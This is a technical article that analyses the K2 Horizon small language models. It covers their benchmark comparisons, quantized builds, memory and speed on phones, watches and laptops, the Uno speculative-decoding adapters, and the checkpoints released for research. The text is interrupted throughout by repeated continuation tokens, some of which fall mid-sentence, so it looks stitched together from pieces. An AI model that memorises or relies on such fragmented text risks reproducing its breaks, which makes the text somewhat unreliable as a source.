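The 3.7B is the strongest of these models at competition mathematics and, on the published tests, at long programming tasks. Qwen3.5 4B is better at science questions and can read images. MiniCPM5 2B has much of the 3.7B's ability, uses half the memory, and is slightly better at customer service and tool calls. MBZUAI claims that the 3.7B has the best reasoning of any model under 4 billion parameters. This is true for mathematics if only backbone parameters are counted, but not for GPQA Diamond, where MiniCPM5 2B scores higher and is under 4 billion by any count.

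### From 8 to 12 billion stored parameters

Despite its name, the K2 7B has 9.0 billion parameters, making it about as large as Granite 4.2 8B and slightly smaller than Qwen3.5 9B. Its extra parameters therefore do not explain its large leads in software repair, command-line work and bank customer service. Those leads rest on IFM's own tests, whereas Artificial Analysis has tested all three of the 7B's main rivals.

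Each of the other three models is better than the 7B in some respects. Qwen3.5 9B is better at science questions and can read images. In September it answered 16% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with the 14.3% that IFM reports for the 7B, but in March it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, to 82% of the questions it did not get right. Granite 4.2 8B is slightly better at programming contests and scores 79.3 on IFBench. Gemma 4 12B is the best of the four at scientific programming and the only one that accepts audio.

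IFM did not compare the 7B with Ling 3.0 Tiny, which has about 8 billion parameters. In September, Ling scored 16 on the Intelligence Index, one point above both MiniCPM5 2B and the estimate for Qwen3.5 9B. Its weakness is that its answers are long. It used 56,000 output tokens per task, compared with 33,000 for Granite 4.2 8B and 19,000 for MiniCPM5 2B. Ling scored 21% on τ³-Banking, below the 25.8% that IFM reports for the 7B, but one benchmark is not enough to rank the two models overall.

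The 7B's ranking also depends on the size limit. With Gemma 4 12B included, the 7B leads on seven of the 11 benchmarks that IFM used to compare it with rivals. MBZUAI's limit of 10 billion parameters excludes Gemma, which puts the 7B first on SciCode as well, for a total of eight. Raising the limit to 40 billion would add Qwen3.8 27B, which solved 79.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in IFM's own tables, compared with 44.6% for the 7B.

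MiniCPM5 2B is less competitive with the 7B than with the 3.7B. The 7B scores higher on all 11 benchmarks in the table above, though by only 0.4 points on BFCL, but it has about 3.6 times as many stored parameters as MiniCPM5 2B.

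## Memory and speed on phones, watches and laptops

A device running a language model has to hold the weights and the KV cache in memory. The weights have a fixed size, while the cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take 2.2 GB for the 0.9B model, 10 GB for the 3.7B and 18 GB for the 7B.

Few phones have 18 GB of memory. When deeonline made compressed copies of the 7B in September, IFM offered only the 16-bit file in GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal machines. MBZUAI's claim that the 7B was small enough for a phone therefore depended on compressed versions that IFM had not yet published in GGUF.

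### Compressed builds and their accuracy

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In the 8-bit GGUF format, Q8_0, every block of 32 parameters shares one 16-bit scale, and each parameter is stored as an 8-bit whole number that the software multiplies by that scale. This takes 8.5 bits per parameter, or about 9.6 GB for the 7B. The smallest format IFM offers, Q4_K_M, stores most parameters with 4 bits and the more sensitive ones with 6, averaging about 5 bits per parameter in the 7B.

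By November, IFM had released six GGUF versions of each small model. *K2-Horizon* gives their average scores on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. The table shows the change in points from the 16-bit model.

| Format | 0.9B size | Change | 3.7B size | Change | 7B size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 GB | (58.8) | 10 GB | (73.2) | 18 GB | (79.4) |
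| Q8_0 | 1.15 GB | −0.9 | 5.4 GB | −1.8 | 9.6 GB | +0.3 |
| Q6_K | 0.9 GB | −2.4 | 4.2 GB | −1.3 | 7.4 GB | 0.0 |
| Q5_K_M | 0.8 GB | −2.1 | 3.6 GB | −1.4 | 6.5 GB | +0.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.7 GB | −5.3 | 3.1 GB | −6.9 | 5.6 GB | −2.1 |

IFM does not list file sizes for these builds. The 7B's sizes come from abenzerps, a Hugging Face user who made copies in the same formats. The 5-bit and 4-bit sizes for the two smaller models are estimates scaled from the 7B's by parameter count.

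The 7B shows no measurable loss in score until it is quantized to Q4_K_M. Its 5-bit build scored 0.7 points above the original, presumably by chance, so differences of less than a point mean little here. The 3.7B is more sensitive to quantization. Going from Q5_K_M to Q4_K_M saves about half a gigabyte but lowers the score by 5.5 points, which is not worth it on almost any device. For the 0.9B, Q8_0 is the natural choice, because the model is already small and each further step saves at most a few hundred megabytes.

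A larger model with heavier compression can score higher than a smaller model that takes about the same memory. In the table, the 7B at 4 bits and the 3.7B at 8 bits both take about 5.5 GB, but the 7B averages 77.3 and the 3.7B averages 71.4.

IFM ran the 16-bit baseline from the original files, not from a GGUF copy, so part of the 3.7B's loss at 8 bits could come from the change of format or software. In another table, IFM lists an average of 85.0 for the 16-bit 7B, which is 5.6 points higher than the average here, on the same seven benchmarks and with the same limit of 65,536 tokens. IFM took more samples per question for some benchmarks in that table, but that should not raise the average by so much. The losses are therefore only meaningful when both scores come from the same table.

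IFM reports no agentic scores for the GGUF builds, although the 3.7B and the 7B are best at agentic work. The closest evidence is for FP8, an 8-bit format for Nvidia graphics processors. In FP8, the 7B fell from 39.1 to 37.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and rose from 25.8 to 26.8 on τ³-Banking. A long task gives a compressed model many more chances to go wrong than a single question does, so the 4-bit build could lose more on agentic work than the 2.1 points it lost on other tests.

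### Community measurements

The Hugging Face user PollardWeights has made smaller builds by measuring how sensitive each layer is and giving more bits to the sensitive ones. *K2-Horizon-0.9B-Pollard*, *K2-Horizon-3.7B-Pollard* and *K2-Horizon-7B-Pollard* give the measurements as perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, in passages of 512 tokens. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

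| Model | Build | Size | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Q6_K | 0.89 GB | 0.3% |
| 0.9B | Q5_K_M | 0.73 GB | 2.0% |
| 0.9B | IQ3_S | 0.57 GB | 11.5% |
| 3.7B | Q6_K | 4.16 GB | 0.7% |
| 3.7B | IQ4_XS | 3.33 GB | 1.3% |
| 3.7B | IQ3_S | 2.75 GB | 11.0% |
| 7B | Q6_K | 7.39 GB | 0.8% |
| 7B | IQ3_S | 5.03 GB | 5.5% |
| 7B | IQ2_S | 4.14 GB | 24.6% |

The 3.7B's IQ4_XS build is about the size of IFM's Q4_K_M build, but its perplexity rises by only 1.3%, whereas IFM's build lost 6.9 points on benchmarks. PollardWeights may have distributed the bits better, or perplexity on short passages may not reflect damage that shows up over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Running IFM's seven benchmarks on the IQ4_XS file would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 5-bit or 6-bit build of the 3.7B is the safer choice.

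The smallest builds are not worth using for reasoning. The 7B's 4.14 GB build has lost so much reasoning ability that the 3.7B's 6-bit build, which is the same size, is probably better.

### The KV cache

The cache stores one key and one value per token for every key-value head in every layer. Its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

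For the 7B at the usual two bytes per number, this is

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

The 3.7B needs as much as the 7B, even though it has little more than half the parameters. The 0.9B needs 2 × 28 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 57,344 bytes because it has fewer layers and smaller heads.

IFM recommends allowing for at least 32,768 tokens of output. The cache for that many tokens takes 4.8 GB for the 3.7B or the 7B and 1.9 GB for the 0.9B, and any prompt adds to this. For the 3.7B at 5 bits, the cache would be larger than the weights. Filling the 7B's 512K window would take 77 GB, more than four times the size of its 16-bit weights. Filling the 0.9B's 128K window would take 7.5 GB.

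Qwen3.5 4B needs far less. AxionML's *Qwen3.5-4B-NVFP4*, which reproduces Alibaba's specification, describes a network of 32 layers in which only every fourth layer has ordinary attention. Those eight layers have four key-value heads of 256 numbers each, so the cache takes

$$2 \times 8 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 32{,}768 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, between a quarter and a fifth of the K2 3.7B's. The other 24 layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which summarises the earlier text in a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the text becomes. At 32,768 tokens, Qwen's cache takes 1.1 GB. Someone choosing between the two models for a phone should give this as much weight as the difference in file size.

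IFM's compressed builds shrink only the weights. According to *K2-Horizon*, IFM is working on compressing the cache too and will release that separately. llama.cpp can already store a cache at 8 bits, which roughly halves its size, but IFM reports no accuracy figures for its models with this setting.

### Why memory limits speed

To write one token, the processor has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory. It uses each of them for only one multiplication and one addition, so it usually finishes the arithmetic before the next weights arrive. It also has to read the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The rate at which memory can deliver data, called the bandwidth, therefore sets a maximum speed:

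$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{weights read} + \text{cache read}}$$

The 7B's Q4_K_M file is 5.6 GB, but the model reads only about 5 GB per token because it skips nearly all of its input table. A phone with a 64-bit memory connection making 8,533 million transfers a second can read 68 GB a second. Rounded to 70 GB a second, that speed would let the 7B write at most 14 tokens a second. At that rate, 32,768 tokens would take 39 minutes.

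Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it ignores the cache. By the end of such a response, the phone would read almost as much cache as weights for each token, which would roughly halve its maximum speed. With the cache included, the response would take at least 58 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to all three models, starting from an empty context.

| Model and build | Weights read per token | Top speed at the start | Top speed after 32,768 tokens | Least time for 32,768 tokens |
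|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B, Q8_0 | 1.0 GB | 67 tokens/s | 24 tokens/s | 15 minutes |
| 3.7B, Q5_K_M | 3.2 GB | 22 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s | 44 minutes |
| 7B, Q4_K_M | 5.0 GB | 14 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s | 58 minutes |

IFM found the same slowdown on server hardware, where every model generated text much more slowly as its context filled. With 16-bit weights, the 7B model reads as much data from its cache as from its weights once the context reaches about 108,000 tokens. In the 4-bit build, this happens at about 34,000 tokens, so compression speeds up short replies far more than long ones.

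Real speeds will be lower than these limits. On Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second, IFM measured 576 tokens a second for the 0.9B at 16 bits. Bandwidth alone would have allowed about four times as many. Each step has some fixed overhead, which matters most when a small model runs on very fast memory. It should matter less on a phone, but phones slow down when they get hot, and a response of 15 minutes or more is long enough for that to happen.

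Reading a prompt works differently. The processor can handle many prompt tokens in one pass over the weights, so the limit is its computing speed. A document of 8,192 tokens takes the 7B about

$$2 \times 6.95 \times 10^{9} \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, not counting attention. A phone that sustained 2 trillion operations a second would need about a minute before it wrote the first token. For a coding assistant that keeps reading new files, this wait could matter as much as the writing speed.

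### Responses that run to the limit

The small K2 Horizon models sometimes use 32,768 tokens on a question, though most questions should not need that many. SGLang's developers tested all six K2 Horizon models twice on an H200, using the 1,319 school mathematics questions of GSM8K, high reasoning effort and an output limit of 32,768 tokens. The 0.9B hit the limit on 6.90% of questions (91) in both runs. The 3.7B hit it on 4.09% in one run and 4.70% in the other. The 7B and the larger models hit it on at most 1.14% (15 questions).

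SGLang does not classify these responses, but most were probably repetitive loops, because a school mathematics problem does not need a response as long as a short book. SGLang also ran the test at a temperature of 0, so the rates may be lower in normal use. They are still the closest published figures to a loop rate for these models.

A few failed responses can take up most of the running time. If the 0.9B model's other responses averaged 1,000 tokens, the 6.9% that hit the token limit would account for about 70% of the tokens it wrote. On a phone, each of these responses would take at least 15 minutes and end without an answer. An app developer would benefit from setting a lower limit for easy questions and stopping the model when its text begins to repeat.

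Users of the 7B may also want to check which version they have, because the 16-bit file IFM released in September probably lacks the later loop repair, as does any compressed copy made from it. deeonline found that the file is labelled checkpoint 2,500, which matches the last step of supervised fine-tuning.

### Software

For the first few weeks, most popular programs could not run the K2 Horizon models. In September, the standard version of llama.cpp could not load the 7B and gave the error "unknown model architecture". Ollama and LM Studio, two applications built on llama.cpp, failed in the same way. Users had to download and compile IFM's modified copy of llama.cpp instead. According to PollardWeights, that copy needed a further correction to work on Windows, because Microsoft's compiler rejected part of the code that splits text into tokens.

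Support had improved by November. *K2-Horizon* describes the GGUF builds as running on llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and does not mention a modified copy in that passage. But it does not name the first version that works, and it still lists llama.cpp among IFM's own code repositories. Anyone who gets the September error can update the program first, then try IFM's copy if the error persists.

IFM published 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit builds of all three small models for Apple computers, using MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. MLX's language-model package did not yet support the architecture in November, so each build included its own code defining the network. abenzerps's 9.56 GB copy, *K2-Horizon-7B-MLX-8bit*, does the same. To use it, the user has to let the package run code from the download, so it is worth checking where a build comes from. hermitdave explains in *K2-Horizon-7B-oQ4e*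 that oMLX, another Mac program, rejected the models until it was patched.

IFM gives no accuracy figures for the small models' MLX builds. Its only speed measurement on a personal device is for the 36B-A4B, which generated 59.6 tokens a second at 4 bits on a desktop Mac with 128 GB of memory.

None of this is phone or watch software. For example, IFM lists no build specifically for Qualcomm's AI processors, and an app developer who wanted to use MLX on an iPhone would probably have to rewrite the network definition in Apple's Swift language. A company could manage this work, but an ordinary user could not.

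### How much fits on each device

The next table shows how many tokens of context would fit alongside the weights if the model can use two thirds of a device's memory, leaving the rest for the operating system and other apps. The figures are for the 8-bit build of the 0.9B, the 5-bit build of the 3.7B and the 4-bit build of the 7B. A dash means that the weights alone do not fit.

| Device memory | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
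|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB (older watch) | 3,000 | – | – |
| 4 GB (new watch) | 27,000 | – | – |
| 8 GB (phone) | 73,000 | 12,000 | – |
| 12 GB (phone) | 120,000 | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| 16 GB (laptop or large phone) | 131,072 | 48,000 | 34,000 |
| 32 GB (laptop) | 131,072 | 120,000 | 107,000 |

### Watches

When MBZUAI said that the 0.9B could run on a watch, Apple's current watches had 2 GB of memory. Electronics360 reports that the analysis company TechInsights found this amount when it took apart the Series 11. The 16-bit model would not have fitted, and the 8-bit build would have left room for about 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the output length IFM recommends.

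The claim became more plausible a week later because the Series 12 and Ultra 4 have 4 GB of RAM, according to MacRumors' *Apple Watch Series 12 and Apple Watch Ultra 4 Have Increased RAM* (2026). Other watchmakers can use the Snapdragon Wear Elite, a chip that Qualcomm advertises as supporting models with 2 billion parameters, about twice the size of the 0.9B model. Android Authority reports a top speed of 10 tokens a second.

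At 10 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes half a minute. But the 0.9B reasons before it answers, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add more than three minutes. A full-length response of 32,768 tokens would take 55 minutes, and a watch's battery might not last that long. MacRumors' *iFixit Shares Apple Watch Series 10 Teardown* (2024) gives a battery capacity of 1.266 watt-hours for the larger Series 10. An average draw of 1.4 watts would empty that battery in about 55 minutes.

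A compressed copy of the 0.9B can probably fit in memory and produce text on the newest watches, but it cannot run there the way IFM tested it. A user would have to turn the reasoning down and keep conversations short, and IFM does not report how well the model does under those conditions. Apple requires a paired iPhone 15 Pro or newer for the new AI features on its 4 GB watches. Running the 0.9B on the phone and showing the answer on the watch would be more sensible.

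### Phones

The 0.9B model suits phones well. It needs about 3 GB of memory, including room for a full-length response, so a phone with 8 GB could keep it loaded while other apps were open. Its maximum speed is well above reading speed. Its weak factual knowledge and tendency to write overly long responses limit its usefulness more than the hardware does.

Running the 7B on a phone is possible but rarely sensible. The phone needs at least 12 GB of memory, the 4-bit build and a short context. It needs about 16 GB to allow the output length IFM recommends. Short replies at up to 14 tokens a second would be tolerable, but a hard question could take most of an hour. MBZUAI's claim is true of expensive phones, if the owner accepts slow answers that are somewhat less accurate than the benchmark scores suggest.

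The 3.7B is a better fit, particularly on a phone with 12 GB of memory. On an 8 GB phone, its cache limits it to about 12,000 tokens of context, so Qwen3.5 4B is the stronger choice. A 5-bit copy of Qwen3.5 4B with 32,768 tokens of context would take about 4.4 GB, roughly half of what the K2 3.7B needs for the same length. It could write a response of that length in about 30 minutes, compared with 44 for the K2 3.7B.

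No one appears to have published a run of any K2 Horizon model on a phone or a watch, so these judgements are based on arithmetic. IFM could easily test the models on two or three common phones and record speed, temperature and battery use over a long response.

### Laptops

The Q4_K_M build of the 7B generated about 48 tokens a second when deeonline ran it on an Apple M5 Pro laptop with 24 GB of memory. At 5 GB per token, the chip must have been reading about 240 GB a second, more than three times the phone's rate in the examples above. If that read rate held as the cache grew, a full 32,768-token response would take about 17 minutes. In this brief test, the model wrote coherent text, produced valid JSON and solved one arithmetic problem, but deeonline ran no benchmarks.

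Cheaper laptops with ordinary dual-channel DDR5-5600 memory are slower. They can read about 90 GB a second, which would limit the 7B to 18 tokens a second at the start and stretch the longest responses to at least 45 minutes. The 3.7B would generate up to 28 tokens a second. Both models fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and the 7B is better for anyone who does not need the extra speed.

Long programming tasks are harder to fit in memory. IFM allowed 256K tokens of context when it tested the 7B on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and a cache of that length takes 39 GB. The 4-bit weights bring the total to about 44 GB, so a laptop would need 64 GB of memory to repeat those tests at the same limit. Many tasks will use far fewer tokens, but a 16 GB machine has room for only about 34,000, so on longer tasks a coding tool would have to keep deleting or summarising earlier work. IFM's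 scores do not measure how well the 7B performs under those conditions.

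## Uno adapters for faster decoding

A language model normally writes one token per pass through its network. Because memory limits the speed, the processor could often handle several tokens in a pass with little extra time. But each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't simply write several at once. Uno instead guesses a short block of tokens in parallel, and the original model then checks the guesses.

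Sahoo, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in September 2026 in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*. Most of them work at IFM, and the "8B" model in their tests has the same dimensions as the 7B. IFM has published Uno adapters for the 7B and the 0.9B. Its November list of released files includes none for the 3.7B, although MBZUAI presented the speed-up at the launch as a feature of the whole family.

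### The adapter

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a finished model behaves without altering the model's own parameters. Uno uses low-rank adapters (LoRA). Beside every matrix $W$ in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,UD$$

$U$ has only 128 columns, $D$ has 128 rows, and $s$ is a fixed scale. For the 7B's query matrix, $U$ and $D$ together have about 1 million parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The whole adapter for the 7B has about 0.35 billion parameters, or 5% of its backbone. The 0.9B's adapter has the same rank and about 0.11 billion parameters, or 13% of its smaller backbone.

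The software switches on the adapter only at positions that contain guesses. The model runs unmodified at all other positions, so drafting and checking share one set of weights and one KV cache.

### Drafting and checking a block

With a block size of four, each step works as follows:

1. The software places three random tokens after the last token of the text and runs the network once. At the last real token the adapter is off, so the model gives its ordinary probabilities and the software picks the next token as usual. At the three random tokens the adapter is on, and the network guesses the three tokens after that one, all at the same time.
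2. The software runs the network again over the four new tokens with the adapter off. This gives the original model's probabilities at every position.
3. The software goes through the three guesses from left to right and stops at the first one it rejects.

If the draft gave a token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the original model gives it $p(v)$, the software accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)$$

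The software always keeps a token if the original model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft did. If the draft gave a token 60% and the original model gives it 30%, the software keeps it half the time. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(p(v)-q(v),\,0)$. If it keeps all three guesses, the second pass also supplies one extra token. Each step therefore takes two passes and produces two to five tokens.

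### What "lossless" guarantees

The replacement rule exactly corrects the draft's errors. The software can write $v$ by accepting it as a guess or by choosing it as a replacement, and the two chances add up to the original probability:

$$\min(p(v),\,q(v)) + \max(p(v)-q(v),\,0) = p(v)$$

Uno is "lossless" only in the sense that a bad draft wastes time without changing what the model is likely to write. Two runs can still give different answers, as they can without Uno, and small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The model will also get facts wrong and fall into repetitive loops as often as it does without Uno.

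Sahoo and colleagues checked this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Over 12 benchmarks, most of them run ten times, the model averaged 76.4% with Uno and 76.6% without it, a difference within the margin of error. There is no such comparison for the K2 Horizon models. The scores in IFM's November table for the 7B with Uno are identical to those in the table for the ordinary 7B on all seven benchmarks that both include, so IFM probably reused the ordinary model's scores.

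The guarantee also depends on the sampling software. I-DLM, a rival method, has a version meant to be lossless, but its published sampler always drafted the most likely token without adjusting the acceptance rule to match. When Sahoo and colleagues trained an I-DLM adapter for Qwen3-8B and used that sampler, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.7 to 63.0. With Uno's sampler, the same adapter scored 68.7, within the margin of error of the original 70.7.

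A simpler mistake is to load a K2 adapter in the ordinary way, so that it is always on. The documentation for *Uno Qwen3-8B*, the lead author's Qwen version, warns that this does not reproduce Uno decoding. Yet IFM's pages for its 7B and 0.9B adapters both open with commands that load the adapter this way. Anyone who wants the speed-up needs IFM's separate Uno code.

### Diffusion distillation

Diffusion models start from noise and turn it into a finished result, usually over many passes. Uno's adapter learns to do this in a single pass on short blocks of random tokens. During training, the frozen model reads the real text and gives its probabilities $p$ for each next token. The network with the adapter sees the real text only up to the start of the block, followed by random tokens, and gives its own probabilities $q$. Training adjusts only the adapter, to minimise

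$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{positions}}\left[\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \beta\sum_v |q(v)-p(v)|\right]$$

The first term is the reverse KL divergence, which IFM also used to distil the 0.9B. The second term is tied directly to speed, because the chance of accepting a guess is

$$\sum_v \min(p(v),\,q(v)) = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v|q(v)-p(v)|$$

IFM set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 1. On Qwen3-8B, this mixture gave 2.40 tokens per pass, compared with 2.39 for the second term alone, so the first term has little effect at that weight.

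IFM trained each adapter on 7 billion tokens from its fine-tuning data, increasing the block size from two tokens to four and then eight. The 7B itself was trained on about 3,400 times as many tokens. Training the 7B's adapter took about 60 hours on 64 Nvidia H200 processors, which is a large job for a university group.

An adapter can also remain useful after its model changes. Sahoo and colleagues trained an adapter before the model underwent reinforcement learning and found that it produced only about 6% fewer tokens per pass afterwards. The September adapter for the 7B should therefore still be useful with the later, loop-repaired weights, and the check keeps the output faithful to whichever weights the user loads. But IFM has not measured this. Its November table repeats September's tokens-per-pass figures alongside the newer scores.

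### A worked example

Suppose the software accepts each guess with probability $a$, provided it accepted the ones before. With a block of $B$ tokens, and passes that take $c$ times as long as an ordinary one, the speed-up is

$$\frac{2 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{B-1}}{2c}$$

With a block of four and an acceptance rate of 75%, each step produces 2 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 = 3.73 tokens on average, or 1.87 per pass. If each pass takes 25% longer than an ordinary one, the speed-up is 1.87 / 1.25, or about 1.5 times. With the same overhead, an acceptance rate below about 34% would make Uno slower than ordinary decoding.

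Longer blocks soon add little, because a late guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. At 75% acceptance, the formula gives 2.30 tokens per pass for a block of eight and 2.48 for a block of 16. The 7B model reached 1.8, 2.2 and 2.3 for blocks of four, eight and 16, slightly below the formula's values, probably because tokens further ahead are harder to guess.

When the processor has spare computing power, Uno can check several continuations at once, arranged as a tree. With blocks of 16 tokens and up to 32 tokens in the tree, the 7B model reached about 2.7 tokens per pass.

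### Measured speeds

IFM ran all its speed tests on one Nvidia H200 GPU, with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an output of 8,192 tokens. It first measured the average number of tokens per pass on real benchmarks, which was 16 for the 7B model and 12 for the 0.9B. It then timed the software while the software accepted tokens at that average rate. The batch size is the number of requests the GPU handles at once.

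| Model | Batch size | Tokens per pass | Ordinary tokens/s | Uno tokens/s | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 2.7 | 176 | 383–405 | 2.2–2.3 |
| 7B | 64 | 1.9 | 3,577 | 5,255 | 1.5 |
| 0.9B | 1 | 1.73 | 576 | 681 | 1.2 |
| 0.9B | 64 | 1.50 | 9,643 | 11,848 | 1.2 |

The 0.9B gains much less. Its guesses are worse, and at batch size 1 each of its Uno passes took about 46% longer than an ordinary pass, against roughly 20% for the 7B. Its relatively larger adapter explains only a small part of the extra time. The rest is probably fixed work, such as choosing and comparing tokens, which takes a larger share of the time when the network is so fast. The adapter's training data may also suit the 0.9B less well, because it never went through the fine-tuning stage that the data came from.

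These results do not support MBZUAI's launch claim of roughly three times the speed. IFM's later figure of up to 2.2 times matches the lower of the two published speed-ups for the 7B. Sahoo and colleagues also claim up to 3 times in their abstract, but the best speed-up in their tables is 2.5 times, for Qwen3-8B. The higher number may come from always choosing the most likely token, which makes text easier to predict. In that mode Qwen3-8B produced 7.95 tokens per step instead of 5.97, which would make it about 3.4 times as fast if each step took the same time. But IFM recommends a temperature of 1.0 for the 7B, and the speed tests used that setting.

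The speed-up on a whole task will be smaller still. *Intent-Triggered Anchoring for Multi-Token Format Units in Parallel Decoding* (2026) points out that total time does not fall as much as the number of passes, because reading the prompt and other work also take time. An agent that spends half its time writing and the other half waiting for tools and reading files would finish only about 1.4 times as fast if it wrote 2.2 times as fast.

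### Separate draft models

Uno is a variant of speculative decoding, an older technique with the same acceptance rule. *Increasing LLM Reasoning Speed* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes the usual form of speculative decoding, in which a small separate model drafts the tokens and the large model checks them. The drafter is fast, but someone has to design and train it, and it often needs its own KV cache.

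Sahoo and colleagues compared Uno with two such methods on Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3 adds a 0.40-billion-parameter drafter that predicts tokens one at a time. DFlash adds a 1.05-billion-parameter drafter that predicts a block of tokens in parallel. The table shows total tokens per second for each method at its best tested setting.

| Batch size | Ordinary | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | Uno | Uno's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
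| 1 | 176 | 289 | 369 | 445 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1,144 | 1,399 | 2,153 | 2,397 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 2,796 | 3,745 | 4,407 | 4,873 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3,662 | 4,944 | 5,351 | 5,733 | 1.6 |

Uno is the fastest throughout, but its lead over DFlash shrinks from 21% to 7% as the batch grows. Training data may account for part of the lead. Uno's adapter was trained on reasoning text, whereas DFlash's developers recommend turning reasoning off, which makes its drafter's predictions much better. Sahoo and colleagues left reasoning on because turning it off cut accuracy from 76% to 55%. Testing with reasoning on is right for the K2 Horizon models, which also reason before answering, but a DFlash drafter trained on reasoning text might close the gap.

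Large batches reduce the gain because the processor no longer has idle computing power for checking guesses. At batch size 64, the tree method made the 7B model about 25% slower than ordinary decoding, so a server has to switch to short blocks without a tree when it gets busy.

### Block diffusion without a check

Block-diffusion models also fill in a block of tokens in parallel, but they usually keep the result without checking it against an ordinary model. They may take several passes, each time keeping the tokens predicted with the highest confidence. Within a pass they choose each token separately, so the tokens may not fit together. If the next two words could be "thank you" or "many thanks", the model might write "many you". Uno's drafts have the same weakness, but the check usually catches such errors.

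Fast-dLLM v2, retrained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is one of these models. In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, it scored 83.7 on GSM8K at 3.0 tokens per pass, and 61.1 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, at 2.1 tokens per pass. SDAR allows a more direct comparison because it comes from Qwen3-8B. It scored 72.0 on MATH500, whereas Qwen3-8B scores 96.2 with or without Uno. Some of that loss may come from the retraining rather than from writing tokens in parallel.

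Unchecked methods can be much faster for a single user. Google's DiffusionGemma produced 17.6 tokens per pass and 836 tokens a second at batch size 1, twice as fast as the 7B with Uno. With large batches, it reached 1,136 tokens a second, compared with 5,255 for the 7B. Its scores on agentic tasks are also far lower than the 7B's.

### Phones and personal computers

No one appears to have published a test of Uno on a phone or laptop. IFM offers the adapters only at 16 bits, with no GGUF or MLX version. Uno's code supports two programs, SGLang and Nano-vLLM, both mainly for servers.

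The closest evidence concerns DiffusionGemma. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* explains that generating tokens in parallel moves the bottleneck from memory to computing power, and reports speeds above 1,000 tokens a second on an Nvidia H100. Cruce (2026), in *I Ran Google's 1,000-Tokens-Per-Second Model on My Mac*, got 43 tokens a second on a Mac Studio, and an ordinary model ran faster on the same machine. Uno also needs spare computing power, but it processes far fewer tokens per pass than DiffusionGemma, so limited computing power should slow it less.

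A phone might have enough spare computing power for short blocks. A phone that reads memory at 70 GB a second takes about 71 milliseconds per pass to read the 7B's 4-bit weights. If it does 2 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds per token, or 32 for a block of four, which it could do while it waits for the weights. With 1.8 tokens per pass, and the adapter's 0.7 GB to read for every draft, the speed could rise from 14 to at most about 23 tokens a second. The tree method behind the 2.2-times figure would need about 380 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, which would cancel the gain.

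Short blocks would also more than double the arithmetic for each token the phone keeps, with unknown effects on heat and battery life. IFM trained the adapter on the 16-bit model, so its predictions may match those of a 4-bit copy less well.

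## Use in academic research

Researchers who study how training shapes a language model need more than its final weights. By November 2026, IFM had published 36 checkpoints of the 0.9B model, 68 of the 3.7B and 70 of the 7B, along with training logs, code and much of the pre-training data. The main missing material is the mid-training and post-training data, for which IFM instead offers programs that generate similar data.

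### Released files

The first table uses the counts in *K2-Horizon*. The last column multiplies the number of checkpoints by the size of the final weights.

| Model | Checkpoints | Logged training runs | One checkpoint | All checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 36 | 11 | 2.2 GB | About 80 GB |
| 3.7B | 68 | 11 | 10 GB | About 680 GB |
| 7B | 70 | 14 | 18 GB | About 1.3 TB |

Each checkpoint has a tag that researchers specify to load it. On the 7B's model card, IFM explains that tags such as "base_final" mark the ends of training stages. The training logs record the loss and regular benchmark scores, so researchers can check a model's progress before downloading anything.

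The code covers nearly every step. IFM used xLLM for pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, RL360 for reinforcement learning and Eval360 for evaluation.

The pre-training data come in five collections, 21.6 terabytes in all:

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web text and questions about it | 5.29 TB | CC BY 4.0 |
| Math-Reasoning | Solutions, study guides and dialogues | 4.46 TB | Apache 2.0 |
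| Code-Reasoning | Programming tasks and solutions | 3.28 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| SFT-Reasoning | Instructions and conversations | 0.16 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | Reasoning and planning in prose | 8.37 TB | Apache 2.0 |

The corpus also includes public datasets with about 9.4 trillion tokens, mostly from Nvidia, and about 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text, but IFM doesn't redistribute either. Researchers can download the public datasets from their original publishers, but rebuilding the Arabic, French and Hindi collections would take more work.

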